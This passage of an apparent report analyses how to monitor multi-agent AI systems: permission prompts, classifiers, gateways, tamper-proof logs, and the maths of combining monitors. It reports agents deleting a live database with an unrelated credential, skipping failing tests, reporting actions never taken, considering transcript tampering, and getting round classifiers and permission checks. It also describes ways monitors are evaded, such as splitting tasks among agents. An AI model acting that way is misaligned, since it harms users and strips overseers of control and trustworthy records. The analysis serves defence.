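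Even with good context, a checker that compares calls with the user's request is of little use when the request itself is harmful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and Claude Code carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic said there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch", since the instructions came from the user. Only fixed limits on what the agent could read and send would have prevented this. A checker that sees only one subagent's context can also miss a harmful job whose parts are harmless. Anderson cites a real case, GTG-1002, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone deliberately divided harmful tasks among several agents.

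### Asking a person

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and gave each one less attention as they saw more of them. This effect, called approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of the launch.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user who refused only harmful commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users must have refused many of the other 7% for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the work done differently. The decline in attention is better evidence, and it would be a problem at any approval rate.

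Asking less often was the most effective remedy. Prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its own workspace and denies network access by default. If the invented system asked a person about all 200 calls in a job, the same reduction would leave 32 prompts, still too many for someone with other work to do.

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This can work for one agent on a slow task, if the user is technical enough to notice mistakes. Anthropic expects it to work much worse in systems with many agents. In the invented system, a new tool call arrives every two seconds.

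Prompts should therefore be rare, and each should contain enough information for a decision. People will tend to approve a vague prompt such as "Allow subagent 7 to run a database command?" A better prompt would be: "Delete 4,312 customer accounts? The request was to remove fake accounts from last month's load test. Nine of the ten accounts sampled have real orders." It should go to the employee who asked for the clean-up, because they know which accounts were fake, whereas an on-call engineer could confirm only that the command is valid.

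The person also needs the expertise to judge the call. Anthropic gave Cowork a stricter boundary than Claude Code partly because an office worker can't be expected to interpret a complicated shell command. If nobody answers within a set time, the safest default for a deletion is to refuse it and let the subagent continue with other parts of its assignment.

### Asking a model

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes most of these decisions without the user. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions, which go further than the user wanted. These are good figures for a check that runs during the work, but both are easy to misread.

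With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would block at least one harmless call in 55% of 200-call jobs if it examined every call and its errors were independent. If fixed rules handled the easy calls and only 30 reached the classifier, this would fall to 11%. The true figure is likely to be in between, because a classifier makes more mistakes on the calls the rules can't settle. A false alarm does little harm if the subagent is told why the call was blocked and can find another way to do its work.

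A monitor with 83% recall misses about one in six of the irreversible actions it should block, and repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass is 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because attempts by the same agent at the same action aren't independent. The gateway should still count refusals and refer the job to a person after two or three.

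The 17% also comes from overeager actions, where an agent tries to help and goes too far. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that is trying to hide what it is doing, or to the invented company's main problem, where the subagent does exactly what it was assigned. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defense inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex examines fewer calls because it reads only those that need elevated permissions. This saves time and focuses checking on calls that cross a boundary, but the reviewer's coverage depends heavily on where the company draws that boundary. If the invented company's subagents have ordinary permission to write to the package store, this kind of reviewer would never examine the messages they leave there. It also would not examine the deletion if subagent 7's ordinary permissions include deleting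 accounts.

OpenAI's preliminary finding is that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident, which is encouraging. But a company that adopts this design should first list what its agents can do without elevated permissions. It should then require those permissions for anything irreversible on the list.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts blocking classifiers in the company's internal deployments in the same category as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and the protection of model weights, and treats monitoring after the fact separately. This grouping makes sense because a classifier that approves calls is part of the system's access control. If the classifier stops working, the company has to decide at once whether its agents may continue.

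### A thousand agents behind one gateway

In Anthropic's 1,000-agent mathematics run, published in November 2026, the system checked every command. The agents, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, using dozens of agents, a researcher directing them and a platform built for the purpose, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. The new run was meant to test whether a larger team could do it with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing it.

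Martin says the team started with 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, with the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and software sent it 19 reminders of the time remaining. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as much output text as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

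Anthropic combined several controls:

- **Separate sandboxes.** Each agent had its own lightweight virtual machine with no internet access. This was partly a practical choice, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to be stopped or restarted when it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.
- **Built-in software.** The sandboxes came with Lean and its main mathematical library already installed.
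- **A common gateway.** All of the sandboxes' outside traffic passed through it.
- **A blocking classifier.** It checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
- **An offline monitor.** It reviewed each of the team's actions.

Installing the software in advance may have mattered as much as any monitor, because Anthropic's agents then didn't need a package service like the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

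Checking file edits as well as commands also covers work that the commands don't show. Almost all the work in this run consisted of writing files and then building them with Lean, so a classifier that checked only commands would have processed the same few build commands thousands of times.

The gateway was also a useful place to control the agents because each of the model's replies, which contained an agent's next command, passed through it on the way to a sandbox. A monitor at such a gateway can read a command before the sandbox receives it. The arrangement also tends to fail closed, because agents can't choose another action without the model.

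The September proof used roughly 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text), so the new run used about 2 billion, or some 19,000 a second, which is too fast for people to have checked. The run is good evidence that a company can check every command and edit by 1,000 agents and still get useful work done in about a day.

The run is much weaker evidence about safety, because a finished proof shows that the classifier let enough harmless work through, but not how many harmful calls it would have stopped. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and the task was unusually easy to contain. The agents needed nothing from the internet, had no customer data to damage, and produced a proof that a computer could check. The invented company's subagents have to change a live database, where a harmful command may differ from a useful one by a single word.

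A common gateway is also a single point of failure, and Anthropic's experience with Cowork suggests that the trouble may come from custom code. The established software that isolates its agents has been dependable, while a proxy that Anthropic wrote let data through. An early version of Cowork also ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure when the machine started made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. A company building a gateway should keep its own additions small, test them hardest, and expect pressure to loosen the design the first time an outage stops all work.

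### One call at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) bases its account on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and on his public post. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of a system used to test changes) when it found that a credential didn't match.

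The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a credential and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The credential gave full access to Railway's controls, including the power to delete volumes. The volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, and the agent deleted the live one, which also erased its backup. The incident took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservation records and new sign-ups, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

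The PocketOS deletion took only one call from one agent, which was not part of an orchestrated system. In a system with 20 subagents, any of them might find such a credential.

| Check | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | No. Crane says PocketOS had them |
| A person watching the agent | No. Crane was watching, and nine seconds was too short |
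| A permission prompt showing the volume's name | Probably not, since the name was the same in both environments |
| A classifier that knew the task | Probably. Deleting a volume with a credential from an unrelated file went far beyond routine work |
| A gateway rule against deleting anything outside staging | Yes, if the call had to pass through the gateway and the rule identified the environment by something other than the volume's name |
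| A credential that worked only in staging | Yes, whichever route the call took |
| A confirmation step at the hosting company | Yes, if the agent couldn't confirm its own request |

The limited credential is the best of these because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a bad call. With it, the agent's mistaken call would have failed with an error. The gateway rule is nearly as good, but only if every credential the agent can reach works solely through the gateway. A classifier would be a useful second check, although with the error rate Anthropic reports for overeager actions, it could easily have missed this one.

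Crane blames the lack of safeguards around the agent and says he used the setup the vendors recommend. He has an interest in that view, since PocketOS also left a powerful credential where an agent could find it. But his complaint about the missing confirmation step is reasonable. The hosting company was in the best position to know that the volume held live data, and its own check would have covered every agent, script and person with that credential.

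A confirmation step is less useful if the agent can complete it, so approval should come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an employee's phone. Delaying permanent deletion would help too. If deleted volumes had stayed recoverable for a week, as deleted files often do, PocketOS could have restored its database that afternoon. The backup needs a separate credential that can't delete the original.

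## Checking final outputs and reviewing the record afterwards

After a job ends, a company can check the final output, such as a repaired script and the message to the user, and the trace, which records every step the agents took. These are separate checks, though people often treat them as one. Checking the output can show only whether the script works. If an agent deleted 4,312 accounts while repairing it, someone would have to read the trace to find out.

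### Checking the product

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of developers who use software agents, found that developers rarely watch the agents work and mostly rely on reviewing the code afterwards.

The strongest output check I know of is the one on the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, and Anthropic relied on three automatic checks:

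- Lean verified every step.
- The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise the agents could have assumed a difficult result instead of proving it.
- A comparison program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Otherwise the agents could have proved a slightly different theorem.

Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and leftovers from those attempts make up about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate. The check still works however badly the agents behaved, because they don't control the standard and everything that makes a proof valid is in the proof.

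Code comes close to this if the tests are good and the agents can't change them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped. The invented company could run its repaired clean-up script on a test database of 600 fake accounts and 5,000 realistic ones, then confirm that the script removes all 600 fake accounts and nothing else.

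The message to the user, that the leftover accounts are gone, is harder to check. A checker who searches the database for load-test accounts will find none, because subagent 7 deleted them along with the real ones. Comparing totals works better, because the database should have shrunk by 600 accounts but shrank by 4,312. That comparison needs a count from before the job, so the company has to decide in advance what a job should leave unchanged.

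Output checks are weakest when the checker can't see a report's sources. Suppose an employee asks why customers cancel, and the subagents are given 900 support tickets and report that 40% left because of the price. A checker can judge whether the report is clear and consistent, but without the tickets it can't tell whether the 40% figure is invented or whether the agents stopped after 200 tickets. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an investigation into the cause of a fault runs without any visible error but fails because it ended too soon.

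The company can strengthen this check by requiring a ticket number for every claim and opening a random sample of the tickets. If a fifth of the claims had no support, checking 20 at random would catch at least one of them about 99% of the time.

### Harm that happens on the way

Even a perfect output check comes too late to stop an action that has already taken effect. The company might restore deleted accounts from a backup, and it can ask for a mistaken payment back, though the recipient may refuse, but it can't undo a leak. Suppose the subagent that repairs the script asks for help on a public forum and pastes in a log full of customers' e-mail addresses. The advice it gets is good, the script passes every test, and the final output contains no sign of the leak. The output monitor has no coverage of this kind of harm, so improving its recall wouldn't help.

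Fortune (2026) reported a real deletion of this kind. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had let an agent manage a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she used it on her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction and deleted everything, ignoring her requests to pause and ask first. A check on the finished job would have found the inbox already empty.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment "can only document the result." The company can avoid this problem by holding back more of a job's effects until the end. Code changes already work this way, since a proposed change does nothing until someone merges it. Subagent 7 could likewise mark accounts for deletion, and the gateway could delete them only after the job passed its output check. The output check would then be a blocking monitor for those deletions. The company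 can also hold payments in a batch. This method doesn't work for a message whose reply the job needs, or for information that leaves the company while the agents are still working.

### Finished tasks that the user would have refused

An agent can also do what the user asked in a way the user would never have allowed. To study such cases, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They drew up 23 categories of failure from a sample of posts, with a model's help in finding any they had missed. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable of the task. A classifier built on GPT-5.1 found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. On 95 posts that people had also labelled, 95% of the failures it reported were real, on average across categories, and it found about two-thirds of the failures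 present.

Mittal and colleagues didn't sort the failures by whether an output check could have caught them, so the last column here is an estimate.

| What the agent did | Reports | Would the product show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | Sometimes |
| Reported actions it never took | 679 | Yes, if the checker looks for the missing work |
| Worked on things outside the task | 498 | Often, in a list of changed files |
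| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | Usually not |
| Exposed information | 163 | Usually not |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | Usually not |
| Launched needless subagents or gave them too much power | 42 | Usually not |

The last four rows total 569 reports, about 9% of all the failures. The true share could easily be higher, because people can report only what they noticed.

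In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories. They generally expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the categories. This suggests that people who rely on checking the result may miss serious failures. However, participants only guessed how noticeable a failure would be, and just 14 to 17 of them rated each category. Those who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who could only imagine it did, so rare failures may look both serious and hidden partly because so few raters had met them.

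The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but its Reddit counts are a poor guide to how often each one happens. People tend to post about things that are unusual or infuriating. How common a failure was on Reddit had almost no relation to how many survey participants had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 participants had met an agent that flattered or apologized too much, but this made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. About three-quarters of the posts that described a failure also came from three communities centred on coding tools.

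*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) tested the same idea directly in a smaller experiment, in which 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. The students regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the output as successful. The reaction was strongest when the agent sent an e-mail to a professor. On five-point scales, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 and their trust averaged 3.10. Only one of the tasks involved sending anything, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irreversibility from students' nervousness about writing to a professor. Still, a check on the text of the e-mail would not have detected the students' objection, which was that the agent sent it without showing them first.

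Checking the trace for broken procedures can catch some problems that checking the outcome misses, but it can also produce many trivial findings. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a model to look for violations. The researchers ran it on 424 simulated customer-service conversations with models from 2024 and 2025. In one, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent did so and got a perfect score for the outcome, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Most of the violations were stylistic, such as remarking that the itinerary now made more sense. The serious one was that the agent never confirmed the cancellations had gone through. However, AgentPex's own model had predicted the plan that included this step, so the agent hadn't necessarily broken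 an airline rule. A company that wants useful alarms from such a tool should write down the few procedures it really cares about.

### What a usable trace contains

An investigator should be able to start from any action and work back to the person who asked for it. For the deletion, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 112, with a link to the user's original request |
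| Agent and parent | Subagent 7, launched by the orchestrator |
| Delegation | Number 4 of 10: delete the inactive accounts |
| Permissions | Read and delete customer accounts |
| Call | The exact command that the gateway ran |
| Result | 4,312 rows deleted |
| Time | Started 10:41:07, finished 10:41:09 |

Ordinary logs usually hold the call, the result and the time. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that nobody can reliably work out the delegation from those afterwards. Let $E$ be the logged events and $R$ the assignment of events to delegations. If no field in the log $L$ depends on the delegation, then

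$$L(E, R) = L(E, R')$$

for any two assignments $R$ and $R'$. The same log fits both, so it can't reveal which is right. Their worked example is faulty, because the two assignments it contrasts turn out to be identical, but the general argument holds.

This matters more when delegations overlap often. If each of the invented system's 2,000 daily delegations takes ten minutes, about 14 are open at any moment. When all the subagents share one database login, any of the 14 could have sent the deletion.

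Adding a session number to each entry only partly helps, because a retry may start a new session, and a subagent that launches its own subagents creates sessions with no link to the original. Mishra and Sharad therefore have a gateway attach the delegation to each call as it happens, along with a record of which delegation led to which. The gateway also translates every tool's commands into a few common verbs (read, write, share and invoke), so that one search covers all the tools. The invented company would want to add "delete", since a search for "write" would return thousands of harmless edits. A blank delegation field also needs a defined meaning, so that an investigator can distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose record is missing.

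Many companies probably can't yet trace all their agents' actions to a responsible person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could do so in all their environments. The paper's suggestion that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments is too strong, because the other 72% would include a company that can trace actions in nine environments out of ten.

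### Keeping the record out of the agents' reach

A trace that agents can write or edit is only their own account of what they did. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some considered editing the log files inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative copy. Keeping the authoritative log elsewhere is therefore worthwhile even when agents know it exists.

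*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a strict version. The infrastructure writes an entry for each action to a store that accepts additions but no changes, and the action can't run until the entry is there. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is a function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

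An intruder who controls the whole store could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly copy the newest fingerprint to a separate system. *InterSAGE* (2026) adds a digital signature to each entry, made with a key that the agent's software can't reach, so an intruder who takes over the model or its memory can't forge earlier entries.

Writing the log entry before the action makes the system fail closed, because no action can run while the log store is down. The entry can't contain the action's result, so the result needs its own entry. An action without a matching result is worth investigating, since it may have stopped partway through.

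These protections stop people and agents from changing an entry later, but they don't ensure that the entry was accurate when it was written. This is another reason for the gateway to log the command it ran.

Tamper protection seems to be rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing systems, calls it the least developed of the attributes it reviewed, though some systems may have protections that their published descriptions leave out. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends protecting the monitor and its records from both the agents under review and the agents that help with oversight. It also recommends sending findings to people through a separate channel so that the monitored agents don't learn what was noticed, but then the findings can't be used to correct an agent while it works.

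### Patterns that take weeks to appear

A good trace lets a reviewer look at many jobs together. Suppose a clean-up job deletes 80 customer records each night that it should have kept. The company's gateway requires a person's approval only for deletions of more than 100 records, so it lets each night's deletion through. After 30 nights, 2,400 records are gone. A review that adds up deletions by job type could catch this within a few days, while the first deleted records are probably still in a backup.

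Some coordination failures also become visible only when many runs are reviewed together. An OpenAI guide to evaluating multi-agent systems gives the example of a specialist agent that misses the same signal in many runs. A single miss looks like an ordinary mistake, but fifty point to a fault in the agent's instructions or in what the orchestrator passes to it.

Reading more of the record also turns up rare events. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching subagents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. If each tool call counts as a completion, that rate would mean fewer than four cases a day among the invented system's 40,000 calls. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the calls would find, on average, at most one case about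 every 25 days. To find them promptly, a model has to read everything, as the offline monitor did in Martin's 1,000-agent proof run.

Random samples are more useful for estimating what the monitors miss, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing some cases that raised no alarm. If people read 300 such runs carefully and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. With 2,000 runs a day, there could still be almost 20 harmful ones each day. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take reviewing about 3,000 runs.

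Reviewing the record afterwards is a poor defense against fast failures. *Cadence* (2026) warns that a severe mistake can become unrecoverable before an inspection finishes, even one that runs while the agent is still working. A nightly review of the trace would be soon enough for the clean-up job, but not for subagent 7.

### What a thorough review costs

The best public figure for the cost of reconstructing a large incident comes from METR's investigation, which used $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, including the work on the message archive. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, partly because the first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, so the planned two days became six. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says reviews that also verify a developer's own logs may take even longer.

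Routine review should be much cheaper, because a subagent in the invented system writes only about 6,000 words per run. If METR's transcripts averaged two million words, which is a guess, the same cost per word would come to about 90 cents a run, or $1,800 a day for all 2,000 runs. The true cost would probably be lower, because a routine monitor can read each trace once with a fixed list of questions, while investigators reread the same material.

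The review provided less certainty than its cost might suggest. METR calls the AI agents that did most of the reading "often-unreliable." One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described one agent's malicious code change, which had an innocent-looking label, without making clear that it was malicious. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

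The reviewing agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. A company can reduce this problem by requiring an AI reviewer to cite the trace entry behind each claim, so that a person can open that entry. METR's researchers found single messages and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, so each entry should also link to its delegation and to the user's request.

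## Combining monitors: a worked calculation

A company can't choose monitors by catch rate alone, because a monitor that reads more items also raises more false alarms, and two monitors may catch the same harmful jobs. The invented system is simple enough to work through in full, but most of the inputs are guesses, so the method is more useful than the totals.

### The assumptions

Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful because an agent oversteps, the plan is wrong or the request is bad. At 200 jobs a day, that makes 0.2 harmful jobs a day, or 73 a year. The company is considering monitors at the orchestrator and at the tool calls, which can block harm, and a monitor on final outputs, which acts only after any harm has happened.

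| | Orchestrator | Tool calls | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read per day | 2,000 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Share of harmful jobs caught | 24% | 75% | 28% |
| Harmful jobs caught per day | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.056 |
| False alarms per day, at a rate of 0.4% | 8 | 160 | 0.8 |
| False alarms for each harmful job caught | about 170 | about 1,070 | about 14 |

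Only two of these inputs, the recall of 0.83 and the false-alarm rate of 0.4%, have a published basis. Both are Anthropic's figures for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic measured single actions, so applying the recall to whole jobs, as the table does, goes beyond what it measured. The three coverages, the other two recalls, and the use of 0.4% for delegations and finished work are assumptions.

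The coverages add up to more than 100% because one job can leave signs in several places. The 0.90 coverage for tool calls assumes that the monitor reads the user's own request and that no call can bypass the monitor.

### Catching more and being believed

The tool-call monitor catches roughly three times as many harmful jobs as either of the other monitors, but a far smaller share of its alarms are real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would work more than five hours a day and see a real one about once a week. The output monitor raises less than one false alarm a day, and about one in 15 of its alarms is real. People will probably keep reading its alarms, but the accounts are already gone by the time it raises one.

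If reviewers came to dismiss two-thirds of the real alarms, the tool-call monitor would do no better than the one at the orchestrator. This is plausible, since OpenAI's responders correctly explained the port-sweep alert in June and still let the run continue.

A blocking monitor can avoid some of this problem because it refuses the call whether or not anyone believes it, and only repeated attempts go to a person. But it would also interrupt legitimate work by refusing 160 harmless calls a day, spread over about 110 of the 200 jobs if its errors are independent.

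Each day, the tool-call monitor catches about 0.1 more harmful jobs than the orchestrator monitor and raises 152 more false alarms, or about 1,500 false alarms for each additional catch. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need 50 hours to check them, which is probably worthwhile to save thousands of customer accounts but not to prevent an untidy edit to the documentation.

Fixed rules greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If they settle 85% of the calls, only 6,000 a day reach the classifier, which then raises 24 false alarms a day, or about 160 for each harmful job caught. An alarm is then about as likely to be real as one from the orchestrator's monitor, and the classifier catches three times as many harmful jobs. This assumes that the rules never let a harmful call through and that the classifier is no worse on the harder calls that remain. If its false-alarm rate on those calls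 rose to 1%, the company would get 60 false alarms a day, still far fewer than the 160 a day it would get without the rules.

A second model could also read each alarm before a person does. If it dismissed 90% of the remaining false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, there would be about 18 false alarms for each catch, and the share of harmful jobs caught would fall from 75% to 67%. But this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A copy of the classifier given the same text would tend to repeat them.

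### What three monitors catch together

If the three monitors' misses are independent, a harmful job escapes only when all three happen to miss it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.24)(1 - 0.747)(1 - 0.28) \approx 0.86$$

Of 73 harmful jobs a year, the two blocking monitors would stop 59. The output monitor would find another 4 after the damage was done, and 10 would go unnoticed.

At the other extreme, the tool-call monitor already catches everything that the other two catch. The total is then 75%, with about 55 harmful jobs stopped and 18 missed. The other two monitors would add about 3,200 false alarms a year and no catches. If misses were independent, they would add the same number of false alarms but about eight more catches, or fewer than 400 false alarms per extra catch. Whether the two monitors are worth adding therefore depends on how much their catches overlap with the tool-call monitor's, which can't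 be determined from individual catch rates.

The combined catch rate can't fall below 75%, but it can exceed 86%. Suppose the 10% of harmful jobs that leave no sign in any tool call are all visible in the plan, like the job that hid overcharged customers from the auditors. Then the orchestrator and tool-call monitors would together catch 85%, compared with 81% if their misses were independent. It therefore makes sense to choose a second monitor that can detect harm the first one can't.

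For cases between the two extremes, a simple model treats the monitors as sharing their misses some fraction $\rho$ of the time and as independent otherwise:

$$\text{share caught} = (1 - \rho) \times 86\% + \rho \times 75\%$$

With $\rho$ at one half, the three catch about 80%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same method to groups of agents that vote on an answer, but draws the wrong conclusion. It states that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could have an error correlation of about 0.99 and still make only 3.4 mistakes per million. The paper's own formula gives an error rate of almost 5% at that correlation. To reach 3.4 per million, the correlation would have to be below 0.0001. When a company aims for very few misses, even a small shared weakness accounts for nearly all of the remaining ones.

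### Why monitors miss the same things

If all three monitors read the orchestrator's summary of the load-test job instead of the user's message, all three will approve the deletion, and adding a fourth monitor that reads the same summary wouldn't help.

A shared summary also limits how much harm the monitors can catch together. If it leaves out the evidence of harm in a fifth of harmful cases, no number of monitors that read only the summary can catch more than 80% of them. Summaries can still reveal rare misconduct. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview and score each summary for worrying behavior. This turned up attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. Researchers also read some of the transcripts behind the summaries.

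Monitors built on the same model can fail together even when they all have the full record. Agents that share a base model and a prompt often share systematic errors, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that these errors can outweigh any gain from combining the agents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design in which several models jointly certify a decision, treats the correlation between two checkers as potentially high if they share a model family, a prompt template or a source of retrieved material, unless measurements justify a lower figure. That is a sensible default for monitors as well.

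Using models from different developers helps, but less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Still, a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

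Acting whenever any monitor raises an alarm also increases false alarms, so that last figure alone doesn't justify doing so. Fifteen monitors on the invented system's tool calls, each with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, would flag about 2,300 harmless calls a day if their false alarms were independent.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) collects similar evidence from programming. It cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote over three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would predict. If that carried over to monitors, the three in the invented system would catch less than 81%. The gain also depended much more on which models were combined than on how they were prompted, so rewording a monitor's instructions is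 a poor substitute for using a different model. The paper also cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the best models from three developers may be less independent than they appear.

None of these experiments tested monitors, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

A model might also be lenient when judging its own behavior. To check, Anthropic ran its behavioral tests of Mythos Preview twice, once with Opus 4.6 as the investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. It found no sign that either model favored itself. That is reassuring about leniency, but it can't show whether the two models miss the same problems, because anything both overlooked would be absent from both sets of scores. Mythos Preview was also much better at eliciting worrying behavior, so barring a model from monitoring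 copies of itself can mean using a less effective monitor.

Suppose the company already has the tool-call monitor, which misses 25% of harmful jobs. A strong second monitor that shares a blind spot with the first might miss half of those jobs for the same reason and catch 70% of the rest. Adding it would raise the share of harmful jobs caught by about 9 percentage points. A weaker monitor with no shared blind spot, which catches only 40% of the jobs the first one misses, would raise it by 10.

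The easiest way to make the monitors more independent is probably to give each one evidence that the others don't rely on. The user's exact words, a query to the database, and a count of accounts before and after could each expose the load-test mistake.

### When the ranking changes

With these recalls, the tool-call monitor stays first unless its coverage falls below 34% or another monitor's coverage rises a lot. The order of the other two is much less secure, and plausible changes in coverage could reverse it. If the orchestrator monitor's coverage were 35% instead of 30%, it would catch as much as the output monitor, and catch it earlier.

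| Situation | Orchestrator | Tool calls | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 24% | 75% | 28% |
| Agents have a route around the gateway, so tool-call coverage is 0.60 | 24% | 50% | 28% |
| Many harmful jobs come from bad plans, and the tool-call monitor reads only assignments (coverages 0.60, 0.50, 0.40) | 48% | 42% | 28% |
| Most harm is faulty work, such as invented figures in reports (coverages 0.20, 0.30, 0.80) | 16% | 25% | 56% |

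In the third row, the company could restore much of the tool-call monitor's lead by letting it read the user's request, because a monitor's coverage depends on what it is allowed to read as well as where it is placed.

The rate of harm changes how many false alarms the company must accept for each catch. It doesn't change the share of harmful jobs that each monitor catches or how people will rank the monitors by believability.

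| Share of jobs that are harmful | Orchestrator | Tool calls | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 10,700 | 140 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 170 | 1,070 | 14 |
| 1 in 50 | 8 | 54 | 0.7 |

At 1 in 50, moving monitoring from the orchestrator to the tool calls takes two and a half hours of reviewing for each additional catch, which is easy to justify. At 1 in 10,000, it takes 500 hours. A company whose jobs can do only modest damage would then be better off monitoring the orchestrator, unless it first used fixed rules to reduce the number of calls to review.

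Measurements don't settle which row is right. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of a set of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that when its own staff used Mythos Preview and earlier versions of it, fewer than 0.01% of completions involved attempts to get around restrictions. These rates differ by a factor of about 200, but a completion is a much smaller unit than a session. If each of the 200 tool calls in a job counts as one completion, 0.01% of completions could mean up to 2% of jobs. But many of the attempts Anthropic counted did no harm, and it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. One in 1,000 is a reasonable middle value for serious harm, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

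### METR's 44 incidents

Real incidents offer a rough test of the coverages. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR drew 18 of them from its own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that asked not to be named.

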